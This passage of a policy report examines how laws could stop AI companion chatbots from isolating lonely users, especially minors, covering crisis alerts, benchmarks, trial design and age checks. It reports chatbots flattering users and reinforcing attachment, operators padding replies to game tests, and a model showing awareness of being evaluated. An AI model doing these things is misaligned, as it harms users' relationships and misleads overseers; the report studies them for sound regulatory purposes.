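The notice arrives just as she opens up, so it could feel like a warning that she has said too much. Researchers have raised a similar worry about AI reminders during distress. The chatbot could convey the same information more gently by helping with the email and then asking whether a colleague she trusts saw what happened. That would turn the notice into a redirecting prompt. An operator could test the two versions against each other.

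Shi and colleagues combine periodic prompts to confide in other people with a cap on memory across emotional conversations. The cap is in tension with their aim of following changes over time. A chatbot that retains nothing between conversations cannot detect that a user has raised the same problem for three weeks without mentioning anyone else. An operator could keep a simple count of such conversations where the chatbot cannot access it, so that the system can time its prompts without the companion being able to bring up old confidences. The count should expire quickly because it is still a record of the user's emotional life.

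Another of their proposals would require operators to separate emotional support from engagement targets such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. Of the replies to the 15-year-old, the flattering one would probably score best on those targets. The useful reply sends her away to write to her friend, and she may not come back for a while if the friendship recovers.

OpenAI has already made a similar promise in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Under this wording, OpenAI judges which time is "non-beneficial".

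Separation would mean leaving emotional conversations out of the product tests and training data that reward return visits. This would have little effect on a general-purpose operator, since such conversations make up about 3% of use, but would affect most of a companion app's business. Emotional conversations would also be hard to separate if, as Shi and colleagues themselves argue, emotional support grows out of ordinary tasks. A simpler rule would forbid operators to count longer chats or more frequent visits as a success in any conversation with a minor.

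### How often to prompt, and whom

A man who talks to a companion every night and is prompted each time to call a friend will soon stop reading the prompt or move to an app without one. Prompts at fixed intervals are easy to audit, but they appear even if he spent the afternoon with his brother.

*EUDAIMONIA* applies its test only when a user mentions loneliness, isolation, dependence on the AI, conflict or withdrawal from people. The same trigger would suit a legal duty because it limits prompts to relevant conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real-world AI use can disempower people, lists things that should not count as dependence, including long conversations, affectionate language and extended emotional support, as long as the user functions normally and has other support.

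That list also reveals a disagreement about how to treat a preference for AI. *Who's in Charge?* does not count it as dependence while other sources of help remain available. Shi and colleagues think regulators should act when the preference grows, before the user's other relationships weaken. Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A preference is a poor reason to interrupt someone repeatedly or restrict their account, but it may justify one light suggestion to turn to other people. If the user declines, the chatbot should drop the subject unless something changes.

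The objection that this duty is paternalistic is strongest for adults, who may know they could call a friend and prefer not to. Anthropic's constitution offers a helpful standard, which is what the person would endorse on reflection. An operator can ask new users whether they would like encouragement to see other people, and let them change the answer later. Someone who wants to be less isolated but turns to the chatbot each evening because it is easier can then commit to the encouragement in advance. For minors, the encouragement could be on by default.

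One case from the Reddit posts shows why timing should be up to the user. A companion helped someone realise that they were transgender and gave them the confidence to come out and begin transitioning. They later chose to end the relationship so as not to waste their new life "by hiding in a digital space". The companion led to a fuller life offline, but a prompt in the first week to talk it over with their family could have frightened them away or exposed them before they were ready.

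### Users with nobody safe to contact

Prompting a user to talk to someone else helps only if someone suitable is available. Telling a user with a violent parent to "talk to your family" is dangerous, so the duty should let the chatbot suggest someone else, as a ban on isolating users should. The chatbot can ask who has been easy to talk to and let the user name an aunt, a teacher or a friend's mother. It then needs only the name the user offers at that moment, not a stored record of the family. This also protects the privacy of relatives and friends, who never agreed to appear in an operator's records.

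Other users have no one to name. In the Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22, about 7% lacked a strong in-person friendship. Poonsiriwong and colleagues admit that their design assumes "destinations that may not exist for all users", and say they do not want to take away what may be someone's only support. Repeated prompts to call a friend would remind these users of what they lack. The chatbot could instead help them find a first point of contact, such as a school club or a helpline.

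In *The human advantage we're not leveraging*, Fisher argues that society has responded to loneliness mainly by telling people to fix it themselves, and that more institutions should introduce people to one another on purpose. Fisher's main example is the trial that paired first-year students by text, after which 33% kept in touch with their human partner and 14% with the chatbot. The researchers had gathered the students, matched them and set a daily task, which few schools or employers do.

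A companion operator could make such introductions too, since it knows which of its users are lonely and what they like to talk about. Legally requiring this for minors would be reckless, because it would connect vulnerable children with strangers whose ages the operator may not have checked reliably, and adults could pose as teenagers to reach them. A school can introduce pupils to each other more safely because it knows them. The chatbot could tell a new pupil that her school runs a lunchtime chess group and help her decide what to say when she gets there. For adults, an operator could offer introductions to users who ask for them, with identity checks and a way to report abuse.

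Group chats avoid the danger from strangers, because users invite people they already know. ChatGPT already offers them. Two sisters planning their mother's birthday could share a conversation with the chatbot and end up talking mostly to each other. A couple might also use one to settle an argument, though the chatbot could side with the partner who writes more persuasively. Group chats will do little for private worries, which people often take to a chatbot because nobody they know is present. Operators would be sensible to offer the feature, but it is a weak basis for a duty.

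### Contacting a trusted person in a crisis

In an emergency, an operator can show the user a helpline, as ChatGPT does in many countries, or contact someone itself. OpenAI says its protections for teenagers include parental controls and notifications to parents. A trusted-contact feature would also let the operator notify someone the user chooses, such as a friend or an older cousin.

The main problem is false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 people in every million. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented, and the second is probably generous to a system that has to tell despair from song lyrics and dark jokes. In one week it would produce:

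1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct alerts

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alerts

About 88% of the alerts would be wrong. If an alert only made the chatbot ask whether the user was safe, these false alarms would do little harm compared with the benefit of reaching 1,350 people in danger. But if every alert sent a message to the user's mother, nearly 10,000 families a week would receive a frightening and mistaken report, and some users would then stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. Trained staff could review alerts before anyone contacted a family, but they would have to read very private conversations.

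The arithmetic supports a graded response. The chatbot can ask directly about danger and offer a helpline even when the evidence is fairly weak, then offer to help the user write to their chosen contact. The operator should contact that person itself only when the danger appears serious and immediate. It should normally tell the user first, and tell the contact only that the user may need help.

The choice of contact matters as much as the threshold. Users should name their contact while calm, and the contact should agree to the role. If the only option is a parent, a teenager who fears her parents will keep quiet or lie about her age. Letting her choose another adult would help, but there should be some check that the adult is suitable, since an abuser could volunteer. The young people in the Gallup survey who had no trusted adult outside the family would still need a helpline or a professional.

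### How far existing laws go

The laws in Washington, New York and California mostly cover prevention and emergencies, and none of the provisions described so far requires a chatbot to help the 15-year-old repair her friendship. China's Interim Measures come closest, because they require operators to guide users on emotional boundaries, in addition to banning them from making it a goal to replace social interaction. But an operator could presumably meet the guidance requirement with a warning that never mentions another person.

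A legislature that wanted to go further could write a fairly modest duty. When a minor describes loneliness, a conflict with someone close or growing reliance on the chatbot, the operator would have to take reasonable measures so that the chatbot offers practical help contacting a suitable person. The chatbot could direct the user away from anyone who might be dangerous, and would not have to repeat an offer the user had declined. Because the duty is only to offer help, an operator would not be liable when a friend failed to reply. When a user asks a chatbot to remember a plan to contact someone, the law should also let it keep that plan for a few days, so that memory restrictions don't prevent the most useful follow-up.

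## How compliance could be measured

If a law required chatbots to offer lonely teenagers practical help in contacting someone, a regulator could check compliance by sending a chatbot a message and judging the reply, by having a simulated user talk to it at length, or by studying what happens to real users' relationships. Studying real relationships comes closest to measuring whether the law achieves its purpose, but it is the slowest and most expensive method.

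### Tests of single replies

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built a test from 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with chatbots. They sorted what users described into behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three language models write messages showing each one. In one of the 368 messages, the user tells the chatbot that only it truly understands them. Another model, Qwen-3, rates each of the tested chatbot's replies for eight traits. Four encourage companionship, such as flattery and presenting the chatbot as better than people, and four set a boundary, such as redirecting the user to other people.

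All four models in the 2025 study encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Among the replies that encouraged companionship, the rarest type put the chatbot above people. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely than the others to redirect users who expressed love or friendship, but it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries when users described loneliness or grief. A single average score would hide this weakness, which affects the users who may most need other people.

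OpenAI runs a similar test for teenagers and publishes the results in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models. The test uses difficult examples derived from real use and checks whether the model's last reply breaks the company's policy on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 92.1% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 92.7%. The model they replaced had scored 93.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

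OpenAI picked hard cases, so these scores do not mean that 8% of teenagers' conversations go wrong. They also measure compliance with OpenAI's own policy, so they cannot show whether that policy is strict enough. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' well-being focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy, so its results are hard to compare with OpenAI's.

A chatbot's reply can also depend on the earlier conversation. Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, gave models equally personal messages after different conversations. How readily the models challenged the user's view of the situation depended on how much the user had already confided, and the effect usually lasted for several turns after the user returned to lighter subjects. A chatbot could therefore pass a test that starts with a new conversation and still respond badly to someone who has been confiding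 in it for an hour.

### Simulated conversations

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond as a user becomes more attached. Claude Sonnet 4 played four adult users, including a computer-science student and a recently widowed retiree. Each user began with an ordinary subject, such as homework. In different runs, the user then treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, did all three, or, in a control version, did none of these.

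The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models. AI judges scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the attachment. Across all the conversations, the two Claude models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, the two GPT-5 models averaged about 0.4, and the Gemini and Grok models averaged between 0.80 and 0.99. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here".

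These averages come from a Claude judge, the same model that played the user, which could have biased the scores. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order, but the two judges disagreed far more about how bad the replies were. In the control conversations, the Claude judge gave an average of 0.29 and GPT-5.2 gave 1.21. If a regulator set the maximum passing score at 1, a control conversation with an average score would pass under the Claude judge and fail under GPT-5.2. The judges also reached different conclusions in 10 of 24 tests of whether a particular kind of pressure made a particular model more reinforcing.

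A regulator could use such a test to compare products, but should not set a pass mark until people have checked the AI judge's scores. People and AI judges may disagree even about how products rank. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), human and AI graders ranked six models on their companion dialogues, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

OpenAI also tests its models against simulated users who push for unsafe replies, and counts the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with its policies:

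| Compliance on emotional reliance | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, users under 18 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| All replies to simulated users | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

Counting messages makes problems look rarer than counting conversations would. Between the June model and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of messages that broke the policy rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a change that OpenAI did not report as statistically significant. If each message carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation with 20 replies would be:

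June model: 1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 20%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − 0.961²⁰ ≈ 55%

Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real shares should be lower. Simulated users are also much more demanding than most people. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the new model with real users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

Twelve or even 20 exchanges also poorly represent a relationship that develops over months. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) tries to cover a longer period by simulating whole classes of students who consult a chatbot. In all ten simulated classrooms, students with an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than those with the standard version. But a language model determined how each conversation changed each student, so the result depends on the assumptions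 about people built into that model. The paper warns that its figures "do not measure effects on human users".

What a test rewards also matters. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, trained a simulated user on real people's messages and had it reveal more only when the chatbot earned its trust. Across 28 chatbots, those designed for role-play ranked near the bottom, often because they offered warmth without much real support. The test is useful for judging the quality of companionship, but it gives credit for drawing out confidences and remembering earlier sessions. A chatbot good enough to replace someone's sister as a confidant could therefore score very well, while one with memory switched off to comply with California's defaults could lose points.

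Inspectors should also test the product people use, because the app around a model can add safeguards or fail to deliver them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that scores from testing a model directly do not reliably predict how the chatbot product performs, although it tested knowledge and reasoning rather than support for relationships.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk". The chatbot refused explicit sexual role-play, but testers with more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts received no parental alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The rating covers much more than emotional reliance, so it does not contradict OpenAI's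 scores. Grading replies is not enough, however, because the chatbot's replies would not reveal that an alert had failed to reach a parent.

### Outcomes in users' lives

A chatbot could do well on all these tests while its users drifted away from their friends, so researchers have to ask the users whether this is happening.

| Measure | Possible question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time in person | How many hours did you spend with friends or family yesterday? | Time together may not involve any closeness |
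| Support network | How many people could you talk to about something private? | The number changes slowly |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel left out? | Many other things affect the answer |
| Choice of confidant | Whom would you turn to first after a bad day? | People may not do what they say |

A good study would use more than one measure, because the measures can move in different directions. If a teenager stopped confiding in the friends she sees at school, measuring her time with them in person would not show the change, but asking whom she would turn to for support might. A chatbot might also relieve her loneliness for an evening without adding anyone to her support network.

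Operators already record minutes of use precisely, and these records are useful for checking whether a time limit works, but they don't measure what happens to users' relationships. An hour with a companion is logged the same way whether it replaces an hour of television or an hour with a friend. Ten minutes can be enough for a user to confide something they would otherwise have told a sister, while someone who spends half an hour rehearsing an apology may end up closer to the person they hurt. Use of one app can also fall only because the user has moved to another.

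### How large a trial would have to be

The best way to learn whether a safeguard protects relationships is a randomised trial lasting some months. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each half of the sample needs about this many people:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the two halves' averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain.

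15.7 ÷ 0.1² = 1,570 people in each group

15.7 ÷ 0.05² = 6,280 people in each group

Halving the effect a trial needs to detect quadruples the number of participants it needs. It is realistic to plan for an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues linked one standard deviation more chatbot use to 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Even if chatbot use caused all of that difference, a safeguard that cut use by a third of a standard deviation would increase time with people by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

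If the time users spend with other people has a standard deviation of two hours a day, an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is six minutes a day, or 42 minutes a week. That is little for one person, but across a million users it adds up to 700,000 hours a week. The average would be the same if one user in five lost a quarter of a standard deviation and the rest lost nothing, so researchers should plan in advance to analyze lonelier users separately.

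The trial would have to be even larger to allow for people dropping out. Only 37% of Zhang and colleagues' participants answered the second survey a year later. At that rate, a trial that needed 6,280 people in each group at the end of the year would have to start with about 17,000 in each. Measuring everyone at the start would reduce the number needed. If people's first and last answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answers roughly halves it.

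Regulators should ask how large a loss a trial can rule out, because a small trial can miss a considerable one. If an operator ran a trial the size of the Replika study, with about 80 people in each group, and found no difference, it could truthfully report no significant harm, but the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.31 standard deviations either way. With 6,280 people in each group, the interval would extend only about 0.035 standard deviations either way.

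Large operators have enough users for a trial of this size. Two groups of 17,000 would be about 0.3% of the 12 million monthly users that Character.AI reported. Outside researchers can recruit a few thousand people, but they usually have to build their own chatbot, as Kirk and colleagues did. Their main trial had 2,028 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations between two equal groups. Without Character.AI's help, they could not have switched off notifications for a random half of its users or seen how those users' conversations changed.

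A law could require the largest operators to run trials that independent researchers design and analyse. The operators would assign the safeguard at random, and the researchers would survey the users. Before a new duty became compulsory, operators could introduce the safeguard for some consenting users. This would provide a comparison group without making anyone's companion more harmful.

### What SB 1119 requires operators to assess

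California's law requires less than this. Under the final text of SB 1119, from 1 July 2027 an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It must summarise the results of any evaluations of each "covered harm", describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and record them.

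The operator must publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents covered harms and how the operator meets the law's other requirements. The policy does not have to include test results, so a parent could learn that the chatbot has protections against emotional reliance without learning how often they fail.

The first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release for a chatbot launched after that date, and another is due every two years. An operator must also have an audit before releasing a modification that it has assessed as riskier for children. Auditors check whether the operator has policies for complying with the law and follows them, and they describe the tests it ran on its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The public sees only a high-level summary.

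Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits. Character.AI's revenue is far below that, at about $64 million a year, and so is Appfigures' estimate for all companion apps combined. The audits will therefore apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google, while companies that sell only companionship, whose products are designed most deliberately for attachment, will probably not be audited before 2032. A threshold based on the number of child users would require audits of the larger companion companies.

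An earlier version of the bill would have produced more evidence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, that version included annual audits, risk assessments that considered data from actual use, and a process for qualified researchers to obtain anonymised, aggregated audit data. All three were later removed. The audit data would have helped researchers compare companies, but it would not have let them run a trial.

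### Whether losing friends is a covered harm

The law covers four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, serious invasions of privacy, illegal discrimination, and "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". Only the last could plausibly include the loss of friendships.

Suppose a 14-year-old confides in her AI companion every evening. Over a year, she stops telling her best friend her worries and turns down a few invitations. By the summer, she has nobody she would call if she were in trouble. She is not in crisis and may say she feels fine, and she suffers no severe harm in any single week. If she later becomes seriously depressed, the definition might cover the depression, but only after she has lost the friendship.

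An operator's risk assessment could reasonably be expected to consider a child who gives up her friends for a chatbot, because severe isolation is a foreseeable risk for some heavy users. But the operator could answer that published studies show small average effects and that a "reasonable child" would not do this. It could then complete the assessment honestly without mentioning friendship.

The law's list of forbidden conduct partly fills this gap. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support, or from claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. Auditors can check this conduct without proving harm, and tests such as *INTIMA* already measure something similar. But the girl's companion might never say any of these things and might just be pleasant and always available.

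A legislature could close the gap by requiring the risk assessment to cover lasting reductions in children's contact with other people or their willingness to confide in them. Operators would have to look for such reductions and report what they found, but would not owe damages whenever a friendship faded. This requirement is fair even while the evidence is uncertain, because the assessment is meant to reduce that uncertainty.

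### How operators could game the tests

An operator could pass a test for redirecting users by adding a line about calling a friend to every emotional reply. In one example from Kaffee and colleagues, a model wrote that it was there anytime and always ready to listen, then added that the user deserved care from the people around them. Longer replies were also more likely to show any given trait, so an operator could add good sentences without removing the bad ones.

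Pairs of test conversations would make it harder to pass with scripted replies. In one, a simulated teenager mentions an aunt she gets on well with, and a good reply suggests talking to the aunt. In the other, the aunt is the person who hits her. A scripted suggestion to talk to a trusted relative would fail the second conversation, and vague advice to reach out to someone would do poorly in the first. Regulators could keep the conversations secret and replace them regularly so that companies could not train their models on them.

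Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In simulated coding tasks at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original work that the tasks came from. If something similar happens with companions, inspectors will also need to check real conversations, which is difficult when problems are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week, so a random sample of 10,000 users would contain about 15 of them. OpenAI warns that when events are this rare, small differences in method can greatly change the reported numbers.

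Real conversations also contain failures that test writers might not think of. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a user complained that the chatbot had asked for his name right after he said his wife was cheating on him.

Outcome measures are harder to fake but easy to choose selectively. An operator could run a trial for two weeks, before friendships had time to change, or count a thumbs-up sent to a classmate as contact with a friend. It could also survey only current users and miss people who had left because the app made them unhappy. Registering the plan publicly before the trial and following everyone who took part would prevent most of these problems.

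### The privacy cost of measuring friendships

Tracking the location, calls and messages on someone's phone would be the most accurate way to measure their social life, but also the most intrusive. It would also collect information about friends who never agreed to take part. An operator with these records could use them to find out who was lonely and sell them more companionship. If the company failed, a buyer might want the records, as happened with the conversations at Character.AI.

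The sample-size calculation shows that nobody needs to monitor every user. A few thousand volunteers in each group are enough, and they can report how many people they confide in without naming them. A university could hold the answers, and the operator would give it only a code for each participant and the group they were in. The university would send the operator the averages and delete the individual answers after a fixed period.

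For minors, both a parent and the child should agree to take part, and the child should be able to answer without the parent seeing. SB 1119 also limits what operators may do with personal information they collect through the chatbot. They may use or share what is necessary to protect users' safety, which probably covers a trial of a safeguard, but the law does not mention research. A short clause allowing independent studies under these conditions would remove one reason for companies to refuse.

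## Which products, ages and countries the rules cover

A law protects a chatbot user only if it covers both the product and the person using it. A 15-year-old might confide in a companion app, in ChatGPT or in the homework chatbot her teacher recommended. Whether the law protects her depends on where she lives, how the legislature defined a chatbot and how the operator learns her age.

### Definitions by function and by purpose

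A functional definition covers a chatbot based on what it can do, while a purpose-based definition covers it based on the use the operator offers it for. Purpose-based definitions usually exempt tools for work, shopping or study.

California's definition covers a system that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong explain that the operator need not have designed the system for companionship, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. It exempts customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. SB 1119 adds exemptions for chatbots that colleges provide only for education and for those that employers provide only to staff.

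New York's new law is broader. The New York State Senate's text covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if it cannot sustain a relationship. The law exempts products made for certain purposes, such as customer service and "research or technical assistance", but only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics.

China's Interim Measures cover services that simulate a personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins, the Measures exclude services that lack such interaction, such as work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools.

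The table below applies the definitions to specific products. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the last column assumes a similar Chinese product.

| Product | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| ChatGPT | Probably covered | Covered | Excluded, unless it provides continuing emotional interaction |
| Homework tutor that discusses only schoolwork | Probably not covered | Unclear | Excluded |
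| Homework tutor that remembers the pupil and chats about anything | Probably covered | Covered | Excluded, unless it provides continuing emotional interaction |

It is unclear whether New York's law covers the tutor limited to schoolwork, because the law has no exemption for education. The operator would have to argue that explaining algebra is research or technical assistance. Even if that argument succeeded, the operator might lose the exemption if a pupil wrote that classmates were bullying her and the tutor offered advice, because the tutor would be responding outside its purpose. The law should let exempt tools respond to signs of danger without losing the exemption.

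Most other American laws focus more on a chatbot's purpose. According to MultiState, they generally define companion chatbots as systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship, and most exempt systems with a different primary purpose. Several cover a chatbot only if it also asks unprompted emotional or personal questions. An operator could avoid that definition by having its chatbot wait for the user to mention feelings, which many users would do anyway.

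Most people who seek companionship from AI use general-purpose chatbots. A law that defines companion products by their purpose, and so exempts general assistants, would miss most of these people's conversations. Large companies have an interest in such exemptions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

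A broad definition can also restrict useful products. The Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of New York's bill would cover educational, research and general-purpose tools that benefit minors every day. How serious this problem is depends on the duties the law imposes. An AI tutor can easily comply with a ban on pleading with a child who says goodbye, but a ban on expressing personal opinions interferes with its work. A legislature can therefore define chatbots broadly if it prohibits only narrowly defined conduct.

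### What triggers protection for minors

Many laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or should know, that a user is under 18. California's SB 243 required actual knowledge. The law firm Fox Rothschild says the usual standard in companion laws is whether the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is a minor. Washington's list of manipulative techniques applies if the operator knows the user's age or directs the chatbot at minors.

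An actual-knowledge standard, which applies only when an operator knows a user is a minor, gives operators a reason not to check ages. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth date gets the adult product, and the operator can say it never knew. This is probably common, since many children use chatbots that officially exclude them. A "reason to believe" standard is better because it could cover a user who keeps mentioning her seventh-grade teacher. A standard based on whether the product is directed at minors covers an app full of cartoon classmates but not ChatGPT, whose users are mostly adults.

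The remaining options are to check everyone's age or to give everyone the same protection. Colorado requires operators of publicly available conversational AI to estimate users' ages. MultiState notes that some states apply certain restrictions to all users, which avoids age checks.

### California's choice between checking age and protecting everyone

From January 2027, SB 1119 requires operators to determine each user's age or apply the child protections to all users. Most of those protections start on 1 July, so an operator that chooses to apply them to everyone will have few to apply before then.

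An operator that checks age will usually start with a signal from the user's device. Eichen and Leong explain that another California law makes operating systems collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, then pass an age bracket to apps. The brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The law treats an operator that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range.

This method is cheap and gives the operator little information about the user, but it is only as accurate as the account. If a girl uses her father's tablet, the signal may identify her as an adult. Many people also reach chatbots through a web browser, where there may be no signal. The operator must then reasonably determine that the user is not a minor, a standard taken from California's 2024 social media law. The state attorney general's proposed regulations permit facial analysis, government identification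 and cryptographic methods that confirm someone's age group without revealing anything else. A user's own statement of age is not enough under these regulations.

An operator could protect everyone instead of checking ages, but the defaults that turn off memory and limit use to two hours a day would then apply to adults too. The operator may not change them until it actually knows that the user is not a child, so a 40-year-old who wanted a chatbot to remember last week's conversation would still have to establish her age. This option therefore suits a product that few people use for long or expect to remember them, while a companion company would probably check ages.

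### New York's rule for users whose age is unknown

In New York, an operator may provide the forbidden features only after using a permitted method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor". The law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, which looks like the usual knowledge standard, but Fox Rothschild points out that requiring operators to determine this first shifts the burden towards checking age.

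The two conditions can work together, although they seem contradictory and the Business Council raised this objection to the earlier version. A user whose age has not been checked gets the restricted chatbot. If a 17-year-old passes a permitted check by mistake, the operator does not actually know that she is a minor, so an honest error probably does not break the law.

Until the attorney general's regulations are in effect, the age check must reasonably guard against evasion. A user's own statement of her age counts only if she says she is a minor. Operators have to give users a choice of methods, at least one of which works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it.

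An adult in New York who refuses an age check can still use a chatbot, but it can't offer personal opinions, flatter the user or remember personal matters from earlier sessions. This removes most of what users pay for in a companion app. It could also be a considerable nuisance to a ChatGPT user who only wants an opinion on a cover letter.

### The privacy objections

Age checks are more sensitive for companion chatbots than for most products because they can link a user's legal identity to intimate conversations. Someone who stole the records might learn both who a user was and what he had said about his marriage. Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that conversations can also become an asset for sale. Even a check that leaks nothing could deter people who need privacy, such as a gay teenager in a hostile family or an adult asking about abuse.

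Ambrose (2026), of the technology think tank ITIF, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification is an ineffective approach borrowed from social media rules. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

Legislators can partly answer the privacy objection. A phone can share a user's age bracket without sharing his name, and an outside company can confirm that he is an adult without learning what he writes to the chatbot. Deletion rules like New York's reduce the amount of data that can be stolen. These protections depend on companies following them, so some risk remains.

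Estimating age also spares most adults from showing identification. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its software wrongly classes 10% of minors as adults and 5% of adults as minors. These rates are invented for illustration:

100,000 × 0.10 = 10,000 minors treated as adults

900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000 adults treated as minors

The service would class 135,000 people as minors, and a third of them, 45,000, would be adults. Only those adults would need to give further proof of age, while the other 855,000 adults would never have to show a document. But 10,000 minors would get the adult product, and many of them would probably be 16 or 17, since people close to 18 are the hardest to classify. Stricter software would catch more minors, but more adults would have to show identification.

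Software could also estimate age from what users write. This avoids collecting a photograph, but the operator has to analyse private conversations. A legislature should let users choose another method, as New York does.

### Keeping minors out or making the chatbot safer

An operator that knows a user is a minor can exclude her or give her a safer version. Character.AI chose exclusion when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) cites the company as evidence that operators can limit minors' access to companions. The group also reports that more than 400 parents wrote to senators in support of a similar federal rule, and that the mothers of Adam Raine and of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, attended the committee vote.

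Little public evidence shows what the change did for teenagers. The company's reported monthly users fell from about 20 million to 12 million between its two chief executives' figures, but the cause is unclear. State attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had declared they were under 18. Even if every one of those accounts had been active and then stopped, they would explain only about a quarter of the fall:

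2.1 million ÷ 8 million ≈ 26%

Minors abroad and those who had lied about their age could add to this, while the company's other problems could have led adults to leave. None of these figures shows whether teenagers who left saw more of their friends, moved to ChatGPT or found an app with weaker safeguards. Character.AI could have helped answer this by surveying consenting teenagers before the change and again a few months later.

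A ban on minors is much easier to check than rules on what a companion says, because an inspector can try to open an account as a 15-year-old instead of judging hundreds of replies. A ban also prevents minors from becoming attached to that product, including in ways that a list of banned phrases would miss. If the harm is rare but as severe as a child's death, a legislator may reasonably exclude minors without waiting for large trials.

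However, a minor who gets past the check receives a product designed for adults. California's law makes this worse by rewarding operators that exclude children. These operators must check ages and publish a description of how they do it, but they avoid the risk assessments, independent audits and limits on what the chatbot may tell a child. The 10,000 misclassified minors in the example would have none of these protections. A better rule would require a few basic safeguards for every user, so that a mistake about age would not remove every protection.

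Excluding minors also removes possible benefits. A shy teenager could no longer practise inviting a classmate to the cinema, and a teenager with no trusted adult might lose a place to ask for help. The experiment by Hwang and colleagues suggests that closing companion apps to minors may also move some of their attachments to general-purpose chatbots instead of ending them.

A sensible rule would keep minors away from products and characters built around romance or exclusive attachment, and require safer design in general-purpose chatbots. Teenagers will need general-purpose chatbots for school, and banning them outright would be hard to justify when the measured average effects on relationships are small. Inspectors would still have to judge difficult cases, such as a fantasy game with a loyal companion, by how the product behaves.

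### The federal GUARD Act

The best-known federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would exclude minors from AI companions. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee replaced the bill's entire text, and the version reported on 11 May appears in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026).

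The original bill would have required age verification for almost every chatbot. The current text requires it only for "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in one of two ways. The first is by showing persistent affection or engaging with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is by having a lasting persona and presenting themselves as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

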